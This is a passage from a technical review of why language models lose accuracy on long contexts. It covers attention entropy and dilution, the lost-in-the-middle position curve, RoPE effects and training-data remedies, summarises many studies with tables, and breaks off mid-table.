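Comparing the rise in entropy with the rise in log n is more informative. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 345 million parameters on contexts of 8,000 tokens and measured entropy on 100 passages. They lengthened each passage by adding text only at the start, so the same 16 final tokens served as queries at every length. In the model with ordinary full attention, average entropy rose by 2.6 nats, from 4.44 at 8,000 tokens to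 7.07 at 64,000, while log n rose by only 2.1, from 9.0 to 11.1. Attention therefore became more even relative to the number of tokens available. The average entropy at 8,000 tokens is equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 85 tokens, and at 64,000 to attention spread evenly over about 1,200.

Dilution would produce this result, but so would flatter scores at unfamiliar lengths. Hu and colleagues sharpened this model's attention, which halved the rise in entropy and restored much of its retrieval ability, so the spread of attention probably contributed to its failures.

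Their comparison with three sparse designs shows that entropy reveals little on its own. Each design divides the text into blocks and selects some for each query to attend to in detail. NSA and HiLS select a fixed number of blocks, while DashAttention can select more as the context grows. The table gives the average absolute change in entropy between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, and accuracy at finding a single hidden target. The last column shows how often the target's block came first in at least one of the model's rankings.

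| Attention design | Change in entropy (nats) | Accuracy at 8,000 | Accuracy at 32,000 | Target's block ranked first at 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.66 | 100% | 75% | no ranking |
| DashAttention | 1.03 | 85% | 13% | 6% |
| NSA | 0.22 | 89% | 25% | 6% |
| HiLS | 0.15 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

NSA and HiLS had similarly stable entropy. But at 32,000 tokens, NSA rarely placed the target's block first in any of its rankings, while HiLS placed it first in at least one ranking every time. Entropy changed most under full attention, which still beat NSA on this test. On a harder test with several similar sentences, however, full attention's accuracy fell from 99% to 4%.

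A fixed number of blocks doesn't guarantee stable entropy either. When Hu and colleagues gave HiLS standard RoPE in place of the variant used in the table, its entropy changed by 2.37 nats at 16,000 tokens and its accuracy fell to zero. They measured entropy on ordinary passages and accuracy on a separate benchmark, so none of these figures measures attention during a failed retrieval.

*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) did measure entropy during retrieval, as the models produced the first three tokens of the answer. It compared 0.6-billion-parameter models that divided the same attention capacity into heads of different widths. Models with 256-dimensional and 512-dimensional heads had similar average entropy at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, but on a set of long-context tasks the models with 256-dimensional heads scored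 35.5 and those with 512-dimensional heads scored 41.2. Each score is an average of only three training runs, and results varied between runs by about as much as the gap between the two scores, so this is weaker evidence than the contrast between NSA and HiLS.

### High entropy without a longer context

*Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest link between entropy and poor performance. It studies parallel encoding, which saves computation by splitting a context into pieces that the model processes separately. Tokens in one piece cannot attend to tokens in another, and position numbers restart in each piece, but the question at the end can attend to the whole context.

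Llama-3.1-8B was not trained to read text this way, and its accuracy on recall tasks with 8,000 tokens fell from 99.5% with normal processing to 81.6% with four pieces, 41.0% with eight and 2.2% with sixteen. The entropy of the final tokens' attention, averaged over all layers and heads, rose with the number of pieces. On a separate task of predicting ordinary text, the correlation between entropy and performance across the conditions was about 0.95 in absolute value.

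But the question tokens could attend to the same number of tokens in every condition, so a longer context can't explain the rise in entropy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues traced it to the attention scores, which were closer to zero under parallel encoding because the key vectors were shorter. The model therefore failed with high entropy but without dilution in the strict sense.

Two methods lowered entropy directly, and both improved performance. One put the same short instruction in front of every piece, so that the pieces shared one attention sink instead of each having its own. The other let the question attend only to the two pieces with the most attention. These results make it more plausible that spreading attention hurts performance. However, the first method also changes the key vectors, and the second removes most of the distractors, so the improvements may not come from lower entropy.

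Selection sometimes lowered entropy below its level with normal processing but left a large gap in accuracy. With 64 pieces and 8,000 tokens, the best version of selection reached 24.9% on the recall tasks. Keeping only one piece, which limits entropy further, gave 21.6%. At some point, a narrower focus starts to exclude necessary text.

### Better models can have higher entropy

Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, found the opposite relationship, with higher-entropy models tending to do better on long-context benchmarks. They trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data but varied details of the architecture, then measured attention on 100 long documents.

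Much of this pattern comes from one design choice, QK norm, which rescales query and key vectors to a standard size before the head computes its scores. The models with QK norm had lower entropy, generally did worse, and put less attention on a hidden target sentence at the end of the input than the models without it. Since the models fall into two clusters, the correlation may reflect other effects of QK norm rather than entropy itself. Bertsch and colleagues also cite work by Yang and colleagues (2025) in which QK norm raised entropy, so the direction of its effect on entropy depends on the models.

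### What an average over heads can hide

A single average also combines heads that behave very differently. In *From Rigid to Dynamic*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that some heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had entropy below 0.00001 nats throughout an input, while in others it varied widely from one part of the input to the next. The same head could show either pattern, depending on the input.

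Xu and colleagues calculated those near-zero entropies over segments of text rather than individual tokens. To save computation, they summarised each segment by the largest and smallest values in its query and key vectors. A head could therefore have almost no entropy between segments while spreading its weight over many tokens inside one. The variation in entropy between heads and inputs is more likely to carry over to full attention than the exact values are.

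As with target attention, an average over all heads can hide a change in the few retrieval heads. If 30 of 1,000 heads went from 0.5 to 6.8 nats, as in the dilution example above, a fall of 0.2 nats in each of the others would cancel the rise. An average can also rise without a change in the retrieval heads. In the full-attention model of Hu and colleagues, average entropy rose by 2.6 nats. No head can exceed 11.1 nats at 64,000 tokens, so entropy must have risen in more than a fifth of the heads, but we can't tell from the average whether these included the retrieval heads.

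Attention sinks make a single head's entropy misleading. A head that puts all its weight on one position has an entropy near zero wherever that position is (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026). Suppose a head gives a sink 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 10,000 tokens. Its entropy is 1.2 nats, which looks fairly focused. Leaving out the sink and rescaling the other weights gives 9.2 nats, the maximum for 10,000 tokens, so the head isn't selecting any content. Entropy can also fall as the target loses attention. If a head's weight on the target drops from 0.6 to 0.05 while its weight on a sink rises from 0.4 to 0.95, its entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.20 nats.

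### Does entropy predict individual errors?

None of these studies compares entropy between the trials a model gets right and the trials it gets wrong. The correlation of 0.95 is between condition averages, and Bertsch and colleagues compare whole models. Either pattern could hold even if entropy did not predict which questions a given model will miss at a given length.

In Liu's river trials, rival statements caused most of the errors and neutral filler caused few, which suggests that attention entropy might predict errors poorly. If a head has all its weight on the target and a rival statement then takes half, entropy rises by 0.69 nats and the model may well give the wrong code. If 32,000 neutral tokens together take a tenth of the weight instead, entropy rises by about 1.4 nats, but the target still has 0.9. Entropy could therefore be higher in trials that the model gets right. A fair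 test would use only retrieval heads, leave out the sink, hold length fixed, and check whether entropy improves the prediction of errors once target attention is known.

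## Why are targets in the middle missed more often?

A model's accuracy can depend on where the target appears in the context, even when the text around it stays the same. Dilution alone doesn't predict this, so researchers have looked for causes in the architecture, the position encoding and the training data.

### The original experiment

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. One passage, the target, contained the answer. The rest were hard distractors, which a search system picked as the most relevant passages without the answer. For each of 2,655 questions from Google searches, the researchers moved the target to different places in the list without changing the passages. The table shows accuracy in percent with 20 passages, or roughly 3,000 tokens.

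| Model | Target 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Target only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo shows the U-shaped curve most clearly. It lost 22 points when the target moved from first place to tenth, where it did slightly worse than with no passages at all. The curve is much shallower in Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B, whose best and worst positions differ by less than 5 points. LongChat-13B's curve is hardly a U, because the model did well only when the target came first.

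For Claude-1.3, adding distractors lowered the score more than changing the target's position did. The model scored 76.1% when it was given only the target, and 60.1%, or 16 points less, with the target in the best position tested among 19 distractors. Putting the target in a bad position lowered the score by only about 4 more points.

The curve also appeared when the researchers used random Wikipedia passages as distractors, which made the task easier overall, and when they shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random. Some models also showed it on a task without natural language, in which they had to find a random string in a list of up to 300 pairs and return its partner. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly at every length, but the accuracy of the GPT-3.5-Turbo version with a 16,000-token window fell to 45.6% in its worst position.

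### Why dilution alone predicts no curve

Moving a target within a fixed text doesn't change the softmax denominator unless position affects the attention scores. Dilution alone therefore predicts that accuracy, whether high or low, will be the same in the middle of the text as at either end.

Position can still reduce attention to the target by lowering its score. A position encoding such as RoPE changes scores directly. Order also matters without any encoding, because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Moving a passage from first place to tenth therefore lets its vectors draw on the nine passages before it.

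A lower score also makes the target more vulnerable to dilution. Suppose a head gives a target at the start of the context 0.90 of its weight, and moving the target to the middle lowers its score by 2 nats, which reduces its weight to 0.55. Tripling the distractors lowers the weight to 0.75 at the start and to 0.29 in the middle. If the model needs a weight of about 0.5 to answer, the added distractors make it fail only when the target is in the middle.

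The 2023 results are compatible with this. When the context grew from 10 passages to 30, the accuracy of the 16,000-token GPT-3.5-Turbo fell by 3.5 points with the target first and by about 10 with the target in the middle, but rose by about 1 with the target last. However, Nelson Liu and colleagues had no access to the model's attention weights, so another interaction between length and position could have produced the same figures.

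BlockSearch's accuracy collapsed even though every document had the same encoded distance from the query, so failure does not require a change in position.

### Do newer models still show the curve?

Later tests show a less regular pattern. *HELMET* (2024), a long-context benchmark, placed targets at six depths in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the target was near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with the target in the middle than at the start, whereas in a U-shaped pattern they would do worse in the middle.

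The effect of position may also depend on how full a model's context window is. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) places the relevant text at the start, middle or end of inputs that fill 6% to 100% of each model's window, and finds that the effect changes as inputs approach the limit. A prompt of 3,000 tokens takes up about three quarters of a 4,000-token window but less than 1% of a million-token window, so a test at one length may compare models under very different conditions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the 4,000-token and 16,000-token versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo had almost identical curves on the same 20 passages.

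Two other tests found no U-shaped curve. Hong and colleagues saw no notable variation across eleven positions. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested a rule at five positions in the file that tells a coding agent how to behave, and found no U-shape in how well the agent followed it (p = 0.94 for the U-shaped component), but the test was too weak to exclude a small effect. The paper tentatively suggests that the curve is strongest when a question asks for a single target, whereas here no question directed the agent to the rule.

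None of these tests covers the frontier models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the eight-needle test at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, so it was no worse at finding targets in the middle on that task. Frontier models could still miss targets in the middle more often on harder tasks, where scores are lower.

### Causal masking favours early tokens

Causal masking lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Xinyi Wu et al., 2025) showed that this rule can favour the start of a text even if no attention head is biased towards early tokens.

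Suppose a network reads three tokens and always divides attention equally among the tokens it can see. After one layer, the third token's vector is an equal mixture of all three tokens. The second layer averages that mixture with the first token's vector, which still contains only the first token, and the second token's vector, which is half first token and half second. The third token's vector is then 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third. Early tokens contribute more because their information reaches the last token by more routes, including through the tokens in between.

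Xinyi Wu and colleagues prove that in a network made only of attention layers, with bounded weights, the first token's share of every later vector approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. This happens regardless of the text, because softmax gives every visible token a weight above zero. Restricting each token's attention to a limited window of earlier text slows the process but doesn't stop it.

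Position encodings that favour nearby tokens counteract this. One kind subtracts a fixed penalty, m, from the attention score for each token of distance. A single layer gives recent tokens more weight, but over t layers the combined influence, up to constant factors, peaks at a distance of about t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens. With 24 layers and a penalty of 0.1 nats per token, the peak is about 230 tokens back. Xinyi Wu and colleagues derive a similar balance for RoPE, which favours nearby tokens less strongly.

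These formulas explain why depth and position encoding have opposite effects, but they don't produce a U-shaped curve. Instead, influence peaks at one position and falls on either side or, if the text is too short to reach the peak, declines steadily from the start.

The researchers also trained small attention networks to find the matching item among eight and report its label. To separate position from content, they put identical vectors at two positions and changed only which one was correct. When the correct position was random during training, deeper networks favoured early items more than shallower ones did, but there was no U-shaped pattern. That pattern appeared only in networks that had position encodings and were trained on data with the answer at the first or last position.

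### Residual connections favour the last token

Attention-only networks lack residual connections, which carry each token's vector past the attention step. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) adds these connections and studies a network before any training.

In an untrained network, queries and keys are random, so attention scores are close to zero and each token spreads its attention almost evenly over itself and the text before it. Chowdhury models each layer as mixing a share 1 − α of a token's own vector with a share α of the average vector over that token and the ones before it. After H layers, a share (1 − α)^H of the last token's vector has come from its own input through the residual stream alone, and the rest has passed through attention at least once.

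We can trace that remainder backwards as a series of jumps, one for each pass through attention. Each jump goes from the current token to a random token at or before it, which on average halves the distance to the start. After a few jumps, most of the traced influence is near the beginning. The residual stream therefore increases the last token's influence, while repeated attention increases the influence of the first tokens.

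Chowdhury's formula also shows how narrow the right side of this U is. The table applies the formula to 24 layers, a text of 2,048 tokens and an illustrative α of 0.1. A value of 1 means that a token has an equal share of influence on the last token's final vector.

| Position of the token | Influence relative to an equal share |
|---|---|
| 1% of the way through | 7.4 |
| Halfway | 0.46 |
| Just before the last token | 0.21 |
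| Last token | 163 |

Influence keeps falling from the first token to the second-to-last, then jumps at the last. It is therefore weakest just before the end, where models in the 2023 experiment often did well. A 100-token passage near the end benefits from the jump only if it includes the last token, which in a question-answering prompt belongs to the question or the words after it.

Chowdhury also describes the middle of the context as a dead zone, where influence shrinks with the factorial of the depth. That is true of the formula without residual connections, where influence in the middle would be practically zero for a 24-layer network. Residual connections raise it to almost half of an equal share in the example above.

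To test the theory, Chowdhury measured how much the last token's final vector changes when each input vector changes slightly. In a randomly initialised Qwen2-0.5B with 24 layers, the measured ranking of positions had a correlation of 0.99 with the formula's ranking. Turning RoPE off made almost no difference, which the theory predicts because rotating random vectors leaves them random.

After training, the same model's influence curve was still U-shaped, but the ratio between its highest and lowest influence had risen from about 100 to about 1,000. High influence now covered the final 10–15% of the text, and sharp peaks appeared where one document ended and another began. So the untrained architecture can explain the advantage of the very first tokens and the very last one, but the advantage of a whole passage near the end seems to come from training.

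### Predicting influence in trained models

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga et al., 2026) combines masking, residual connections and position encoding in one calculation. It estimates how much of each layer's output comes from attention and how much from the residual stream, then multiplies the layers' effects together to predict how much each input position influences the last token.

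They prove three tendencies, assuming that later tokens on average attend to later positions. Each additional layer of causal attention moves influence towards the start. A stronger residual stream and a position encoding that favours recent tokens each move it towards the end. The balance between these tendencies differs from model to model, and the proofs don't imply that it always produces a U-shape. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, similarly conclude that neither masking nor residual connections alone make a U-shape inevitable.

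Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their predictions with measured influence in 30 combinations of model and text collection, using models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. Influence would have to move an average of 9% of the text's length to turn the predicted profile into the measured one. The distance was 62% for a version with attention only and 60% for a version that gave attention and the residual stream equal weight in every layer.

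They also strengthened or weakened the output of attention inside six models. Influence moved towards the start or the end as predicted in all 24 comparisons. This is good evidence that the balance between attention and the residual stream helps determine which positions have influence.

The theory depends on training more than its name suggests. As Chowdhury points out, the balance comes from measurements on trained models, so a good match can't show that the architecture alone creates the bias. For models with RoPE, the calculation also uses attention patterns averaged over real text. The main comparisons used texts of 256 tokens, with some at 2,048, far below the lengths at which retrieval usually becomes difficult.

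### Does influence predict errors?

None of these studies tests its theory against the retrieval errors of a full language model. Xinyi Wu and colleagues compared their theory with retrieval accuracy, but only in small networks trained for the purpose. Chowdhury says that the influence measure does not measure retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between the two to future work. There are good reasons to doubt that influence and retrieval accuracy are closely connected.

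Average influence describes what a model uses to predict ordinary text, where the next word often depends on the last few, but retrieval depends on a few selective heads. A token that scores 6.9 nats higher than another gets 1,000 times its attention weight, a ratio as large as the one between the highest and lowest influence in the trained Qwen2. Gao and colleagues measured margins of 7 to 10 nats over neutral filler in the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Attention weight and influence aren't directly comparable, but a learned preference of that size could plausibly outweigh a structural disadvantage.

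The models' behaviour also varies more than a fixed architectural bias would suggest. Nelson Liu and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama-2, all with causal masking and residual connections. The 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models did best with targets at the start or end, while the 7-billion-parameter model favoured only the end. The larger models have more layers, so their stronger preference for the start fits the masking theory. But training the 13-billion-parameter model further to follow instructions cut the gap between its best and worst positions from 20 points to 10, with no change in architecture.

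The same study tested Flan-UL2, whose encoder has no causal mask, so each token can attend to those before and after it. Within the model's training length of 2,048 tokens, performance at the best and worst positions differed by only 1.9 points, but longer inputs produced a U-shaped curve here too. Causal masking may therefore contribute to the curve, but it isn't necessary for one to appear.

When the researchers put the string to look up before the list as well as after it, every model became nearly perfect at finding its partner. With 300 pairs, the 16,000-token GPT-3.5-Turbo went from 45.6% in its worst position to 100%. The architecture hadn't changed, so it wasn't preventing the models from using information in the middle. Seeing the string first presumably let the model mark the matching pair as it read the list. The same change barely helped with the Wikipedia questions, where finding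 the right passage takes more than matching a string.

An architectural bias could still matter indirectly, by making some skills harder to learn. Chowdhury argues that the middle receives weaker training signals because they travel back along the same routes that carry information forward. He found that the dip in the middle deepened over the first 100 training steps of a new model, which is a tiny part of normal training. Training data that mostly require retrieval from the two ends could produce the same dip, as the next section discusses.

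### Correcting attention for position

If positional bias works through attention, correcting the attention weights should help. Hsieh and colleagues tried this in *Found in the Middle* (2024). According to Chowdhury, they found that models give more attention to passages at the start and end regardless of relevance. When they subtracted the attention due only to position, the models used passages in the middle significantly better.

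Correcting attention for position is more informative than correlating attention with accuracy, because it changes the attention. The correction doesn't show the model which passage is right, since it increases attention to every passage in the middle, including the distractors. If the model then picks the right passage, it must already have been able to distinguish the target from the distractors.

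The result suggests that the curve comes at least partly from attention scores or weights that are too low in the middle. It doesn't show that dilution is the cause, because the correction removes a disadvantage that exists even when the length and the number of competitors are fixed. The improvement also doesn't rule out other effects of position, since extra attention could compensate for a weakness elsewhere, such as less useful vectors for passages in the middle.

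### RoPE can change which token wins

RoPE gives a more specific reason why distance might lower a target's score. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed as the position increases. For one query and one key at distance d, the attention score is

score = sum over pairs of strength × cos(speed × d + starting angle)

The content of the two tokens determines the strengths and starting angles. The pairs turn at very different speeds. With settings like those of Llama 3, the fastest pair turns more than 5,200 times over 32,768 tokens, while the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn.

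*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) studies two problems that this can cause. One is semantic reversal, in which a query gives one key a higher score than another when both are at distance zero, but a lower score when both are farther away. Suppose the slow pairs give the target a constant margin of 3 nats over a distractor, and one fast pair adds 5 × cos(d), where d is the distance in tokens. The margin is 8 at distance zero and about −2 at three tokens, and it is negative at roughly 30% of all distances. If the fast pair added only 2 × cos(d), the margin would never fall below 1.

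The other problem, positional insensitivity, is that the score hardly changes when a key moves by one token. A head then can't easily distinguish neighbouring positions, which matters if the question asks for the item just before or after another. Slow pairs cause this because they barely rotate from one token to the next. Fast pairs solve it, but they also cause the reversals, and their sum over many distances behaves much like random noise.

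Wu, Du and Peng prove that this trade-off can limit the context length. Beyond some length, a comparison between two keys must either reverse too often or respond too weakly to a one-token shift. The limit depends on how much of each problem is acceptable and on several technical conditions. It applies to one comparison in one head of one layer, so a model with many heads could use some to match content and others to track position.

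In a reversal, unlike in dilution, a distractor outscores the target, so sharpening the softmax doesn't help. Added text can cause a reversal by moving the tokens farther from the query, even if the added text attracts no attention.

But neither problem explains a U-shaped curve. The fast pairs make the margin rise and fall irregularly with distance, so they could cause errors at scattered positions rather than mostly in the middle. The definition of a reversal also assumes that both keys are at the same distance, while a real target and distractor are at different distances. The number of reversals measures how fragile a preference is, not how often a model chooses wrongly.

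### What 49 task settings show

Wu, Du and Peng applied these measures to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in 49 task settings from nine benchmark sources. They took queries and keys from the models' normal runs and recalculated the scores as if the tokens were different distances apart. They then ranked the settings by each problem and compared the two rankings.

Reasoning tasks ranked relatively high for reversals, and retrieval tasks with several similar keys ranked relatively high for insensitivity. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.66, but they differed sharply on tasks that require retrieving a neighbouring item, which took the top three places for reversals in Qwen but places 34 to 38 in Llama. Because the ranks only compare tasks with one another, they don't establish that either problem is common enough to cause most of the errors.

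The researchers also changed the fast pairs in selected heads, without retraining. They weakened the fast pairs or stopped them from rotating for tasks more prone to reversals, and strengthened them for the other tasks. Accuracy improved in 31 of the 49 settings for Qwen, by up to 20 points, and in 32 for Llama, by up to 25 points.

These figures overstate the benefit. In each setting, Wu, Du and Peng tried several strengths on a set of examples and reported the best result on those same examples. If the scores of three changes differed from the original only by chance, the best of the three would still beat the original about three times in four. Improvement in about 64% of settings is therefore weak evidence by itself. The largest gains are harder to dismiss, but a fair estimate would require choosing the strength on one set of examples, measuring accuracy on another, and checking whether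 the recommended direction beats the opposite one.

### Switching RoPE off

Bansal and colleagues switched RoPE off to test whether position encoding or dilution causes long-context failures. They ran Qwen3-4B on the bank logs and code bugs described earlier, letting it write out its reasoning and leaving its weights unchanged. They averaged target attention over every layer and head.

| Task and context length (tokens) | Accuracy with RoPE | Accuracy without | Target attention with RoPE | Target attention without |
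|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank logs, 512 | 36.0% | 34.0% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Bank logs, 2,536 | 6.0% | 5.0% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Bank logs, 5,120 | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Bank logs, 9,560 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Code bugs, 512 | 50.0% | 47.4% | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Code bugs, 2,050 | 21.6% | 16.2% | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Code bugs, 7,450 | 17.2% | 10.6% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Code bugs, 10,000 | 10.0% | 3.0% | 0.12 | 0.04 |

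Accuracy and attention to the target fell as the context got longer, both with and without RoPE, but they fell faster without it. Bansal and colleagues conclude that dilution is the main cause of failure on these tasks.

The figures with RoPE fit dilution fairly well. If the competing part of the softmax denominator grew in proportion to the context, target attention at the longest lengths would be about 0.04 for the bank logs and 0.08 for the code. The measured values are 0.04 and 0.12. This is only a rough check, because an average over all heads may not behave like a single head.

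Switching RoPE off provides much weaker evidence. Qwen3-4B learned all its query and key matrices with the rotations in place. Without them, its heads receive scores that did not occur in training, and those that find a token by its distance from another can no longer do so. Switching RoPE off therefore damages the model as well as removing a source of positional bias, and this damage could easily have hidden any benefit if RoPE had been harming retrieval at long distances.

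The table shows signs of such damage. If only the number of tokens had changed, the same rough calculation would put target attention in the version without RoPE at about 0.04 and 0.07 at the longest lengths, but the measured values are 0.01 and 0.04. Something besides the number of tokens must have lowered the target's score relative to the others. The model could have been damaged even though the losses at 512 tokens were small, because short inputs may depend less on the missing information.

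A fairer test would be to train two models on the same data, one with RoPE and one without, and compare how their target attention and accuracy change with length, though the two models would still learn different ways to retrieve text. Researchers could also keep the trained model and change only the distance between the question and the target, but the masking experiments that did this created gaps unlike anything in training. To test the middle specifically, researchers would also have to vary the target's position within each length, which Bansal and colleagues did not report doing for this comparison.

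## How much of the weakness comes from training data?

If the last few words are usually enough to predict the next one, training does little to teach a model large score margins for distant text. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (Shengnan An, Ma and colleagues, 2024) suggests that training data also causes the U-shaped position curve. In pre-training on ordinary text, nearby tokens matter most. In later training on instructions and replies, the system message, which usually comes first, strongly influences the reply. A model trained on both could learn that important information is at the start and end of the context.

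### Training models to recall lists

In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested a version of this idea without natural text. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2 1B from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In the free recall task, the model had to output every noun in any order, so every position mattered equally. In the running span task, it had to output only the last n nouns, with n between 1 and 7. If each n is equally likely, the model needs the last noun in every trial and the seventh from last in one trial out of seven, and it never needs earlier nouns. A combined task required both.

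After training on free recall, the models recalled nearly all the nouns but tended to list them in order from the first. Training on running span made them better at recalling the most recent nouns. Only training on the combined task produced a U-shaped accuracy curve in the two GPT-2 models. Llama still recalled almost everything, but now began from either end of the list. A task in which models continued a sequence of symbols gave similar results, with a much shallower U for Llama. The researchers attribute Llama's advantage to greater model complexity, but GPT-2 Large is not much smaller than Llama, so other differences in design may matter as much.

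The task's demands explain the right side of the U better than the left. The combined task rewards the last seven nouns more than the rest, but it never rewards the first nouns more than the middle ones. Salvatore and colleagues therefore attribute the advantage of early items partly to reading left to right, which fits the structural bias found in untrained networks. As a control, they trained two other designs on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time, strongly favoured early items. T5, whose encoder lets each item attend to items on both sides, had a flat curve and was about equally likely to begin recall at any point in the list. The two designs differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading direction.

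The researchers also disabled attention layers that contained strong attention sinks. This harmed free recall and removed the U-shape from the GPT-2 models in the combined task, but had no significant effect on running span. Disabling a layer also removes everything else it does, so losing the sinks may not have caused these changes.

These experiments show that an uneven mixture of retrieval demands can produce a U-shape, but not that real training data contains such a mixture. The lists contained no irrelevant text, so the results can't explain why distractors or added length cause errors.

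### How often does a model see long distances?

Chenxin An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, proposed that models learn long distances poorly because they rarely encounter them. In a sequence of L tokens, the number of token pairs at distance i is

pairs at distance i = L − i

A sequence of 2,048 tokens has 2,047 pairs of tokens that are one position apart, but only one pair that is 2,047 positions apart. When SlimPajama, a common pre-training dataset, was cut into sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, less than 20% of all pairs were at least 1,024 positions apart, and less than 5% were at least 1,536 apart.

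A shortage of long documents accounts for little of this imbalance. If every sequence were full, the same two shares would still be only about 25% and 6%. The shortage matters more when the training length is 128,000 tokens, because few natural texts are that long.

To test the effect on retrieval, Chenxin An and colleagues trained two models of 1.3 billion parameters, one on sequences of 2,000 tokens and the other on sequences of 4,000. They measured the longest context in which each model could find at least two of four hidden numbers. The model trained on longer sequences reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion training tokens, while the other needed about a trillion to reach the same length. But both could handle 1,280 tokens once that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in their training data. This supports the idea that exposure to a distance matters, though two models are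 too few to separate it from other effects of training on longer sequences.

The paper's STRING method provides a stronger test, because it changes the distances without retraining the model or altering the text. It replaces the rarest distances with smaller ones that were more common in training. In a 128,000-token context, for example, it treats a token 100,000 positions away as if it were about 57,000 away. Across seven models, average accuracy on the four-number test rose from 67.8% to 85.7%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 66.0% to 95.2%.

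The number of tokens in the softmax denominator hardly changed, so token count alone can't explain the original failures. Distance was probably lowering the target's attention score. It is less certain that this happened because long distances are rare in training. Three other methods that remap distances in a similar way changed the average by between −0.5 and +5.3 points. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B also scored 98.0% and 99.8% at their full training lengths without any remapping, even though long distances are relatively rare in any training sequence. Enough training, or a large enough model, can apparently overcome that rarity.

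If models struggle with long distances because those distances are rare in training data, they should fail most at the start of the context when the question comes last, since that text is farthest from the question. Chenxin An and colleagues found most failures there. This may help explain why some models do worse at the start than in the middle, but it can't explain a U-shaped curve, where models do worst in the middle.

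*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the argument in terms of gradients, which are used to adjust the model's parameters during training. If long distances are rare enough, they contribute almost nothing to the average gradient. But even a distance that appears in a small share of pairs can occur billions of times. How often the distant text is useful may matter more. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a training recipe based on this idea. It keeps long documents whose later text is easier to predict with the distant context than without it, because length alone gives the model limited practice at using distant context.

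### Putting the answer everywhere

If models miss information in the middle of a context because their training data rarely requires them to use it, training on examples with answers in every position should help. Shengnan An and colleagues built such a dataset for Mistral-7B. They joined 128-token pieces of news text into contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, placed the pieces needed for the answer at random positions, and had GPT-4-Turbo write the questions. The dataset contained 1.1 million long examples with questions that required one piece to answer and 300,000 with questions that required several.

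They tested the resulting model, FILM-7B, on finding sentences, code functions and database entries in 32,000-token contexts. Average performance rose from 47.3 to 85.9, and the gap between the best and worst positions fell from 56.2 points to 13.9. The model kept the same causal mask and residual connections, so these can't have made the original gap unavoidable. But the researchers didn't train a comparison model on the same number of questions about long texts with answers only at the beginning or end. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice with long texts in general.

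Much less training can also flatten the curve. In *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks*, Xiong, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B on 350 prompts that each listed 85 small dictionaries of numbers and asked for the value of one key. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 150 harder prompts, in which wrong keys shared some numbers with the right one. Both models then got better at finding answers among 20 Wikipedia passages. GPT-3.5 Turbo's U-shaped curve became flatter, and Mistral lost much of its bias toward the start of the context. Mistral's training set held fewer than 1.4 million tokens, so the training probably drew out an ability the model already had.

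This gain depended on the distractors. When Xiong and colleagues used distractors that a search system had ranked as relevant to the question, the trained versions of Mistral did not improve significantly. So training can reduce positional bias without reducing the harm from hard distractors.

### Training with distractors

Researchers have since added irrelevant or misleading text to the training examples. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) studies models that write less reasoning when irrelevant text precedes a problem. Its training examples included up to 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare or unrelated conversation. After training, the model's reasoning length was much more stable on mathematics problems with 16,000 or 32,000 irrelevant tokens, but it still performed worse than it did without them.

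The training objective matters when distractors are hard. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions accompanied by random documents, unrelated chats or misleading text written for each question, then tested them on eleven benchmarks with similar additions. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | With unrelated chat | With hard distractors |
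|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 24.6 |
| Imitating example answers | 21.7 | 16.7 |
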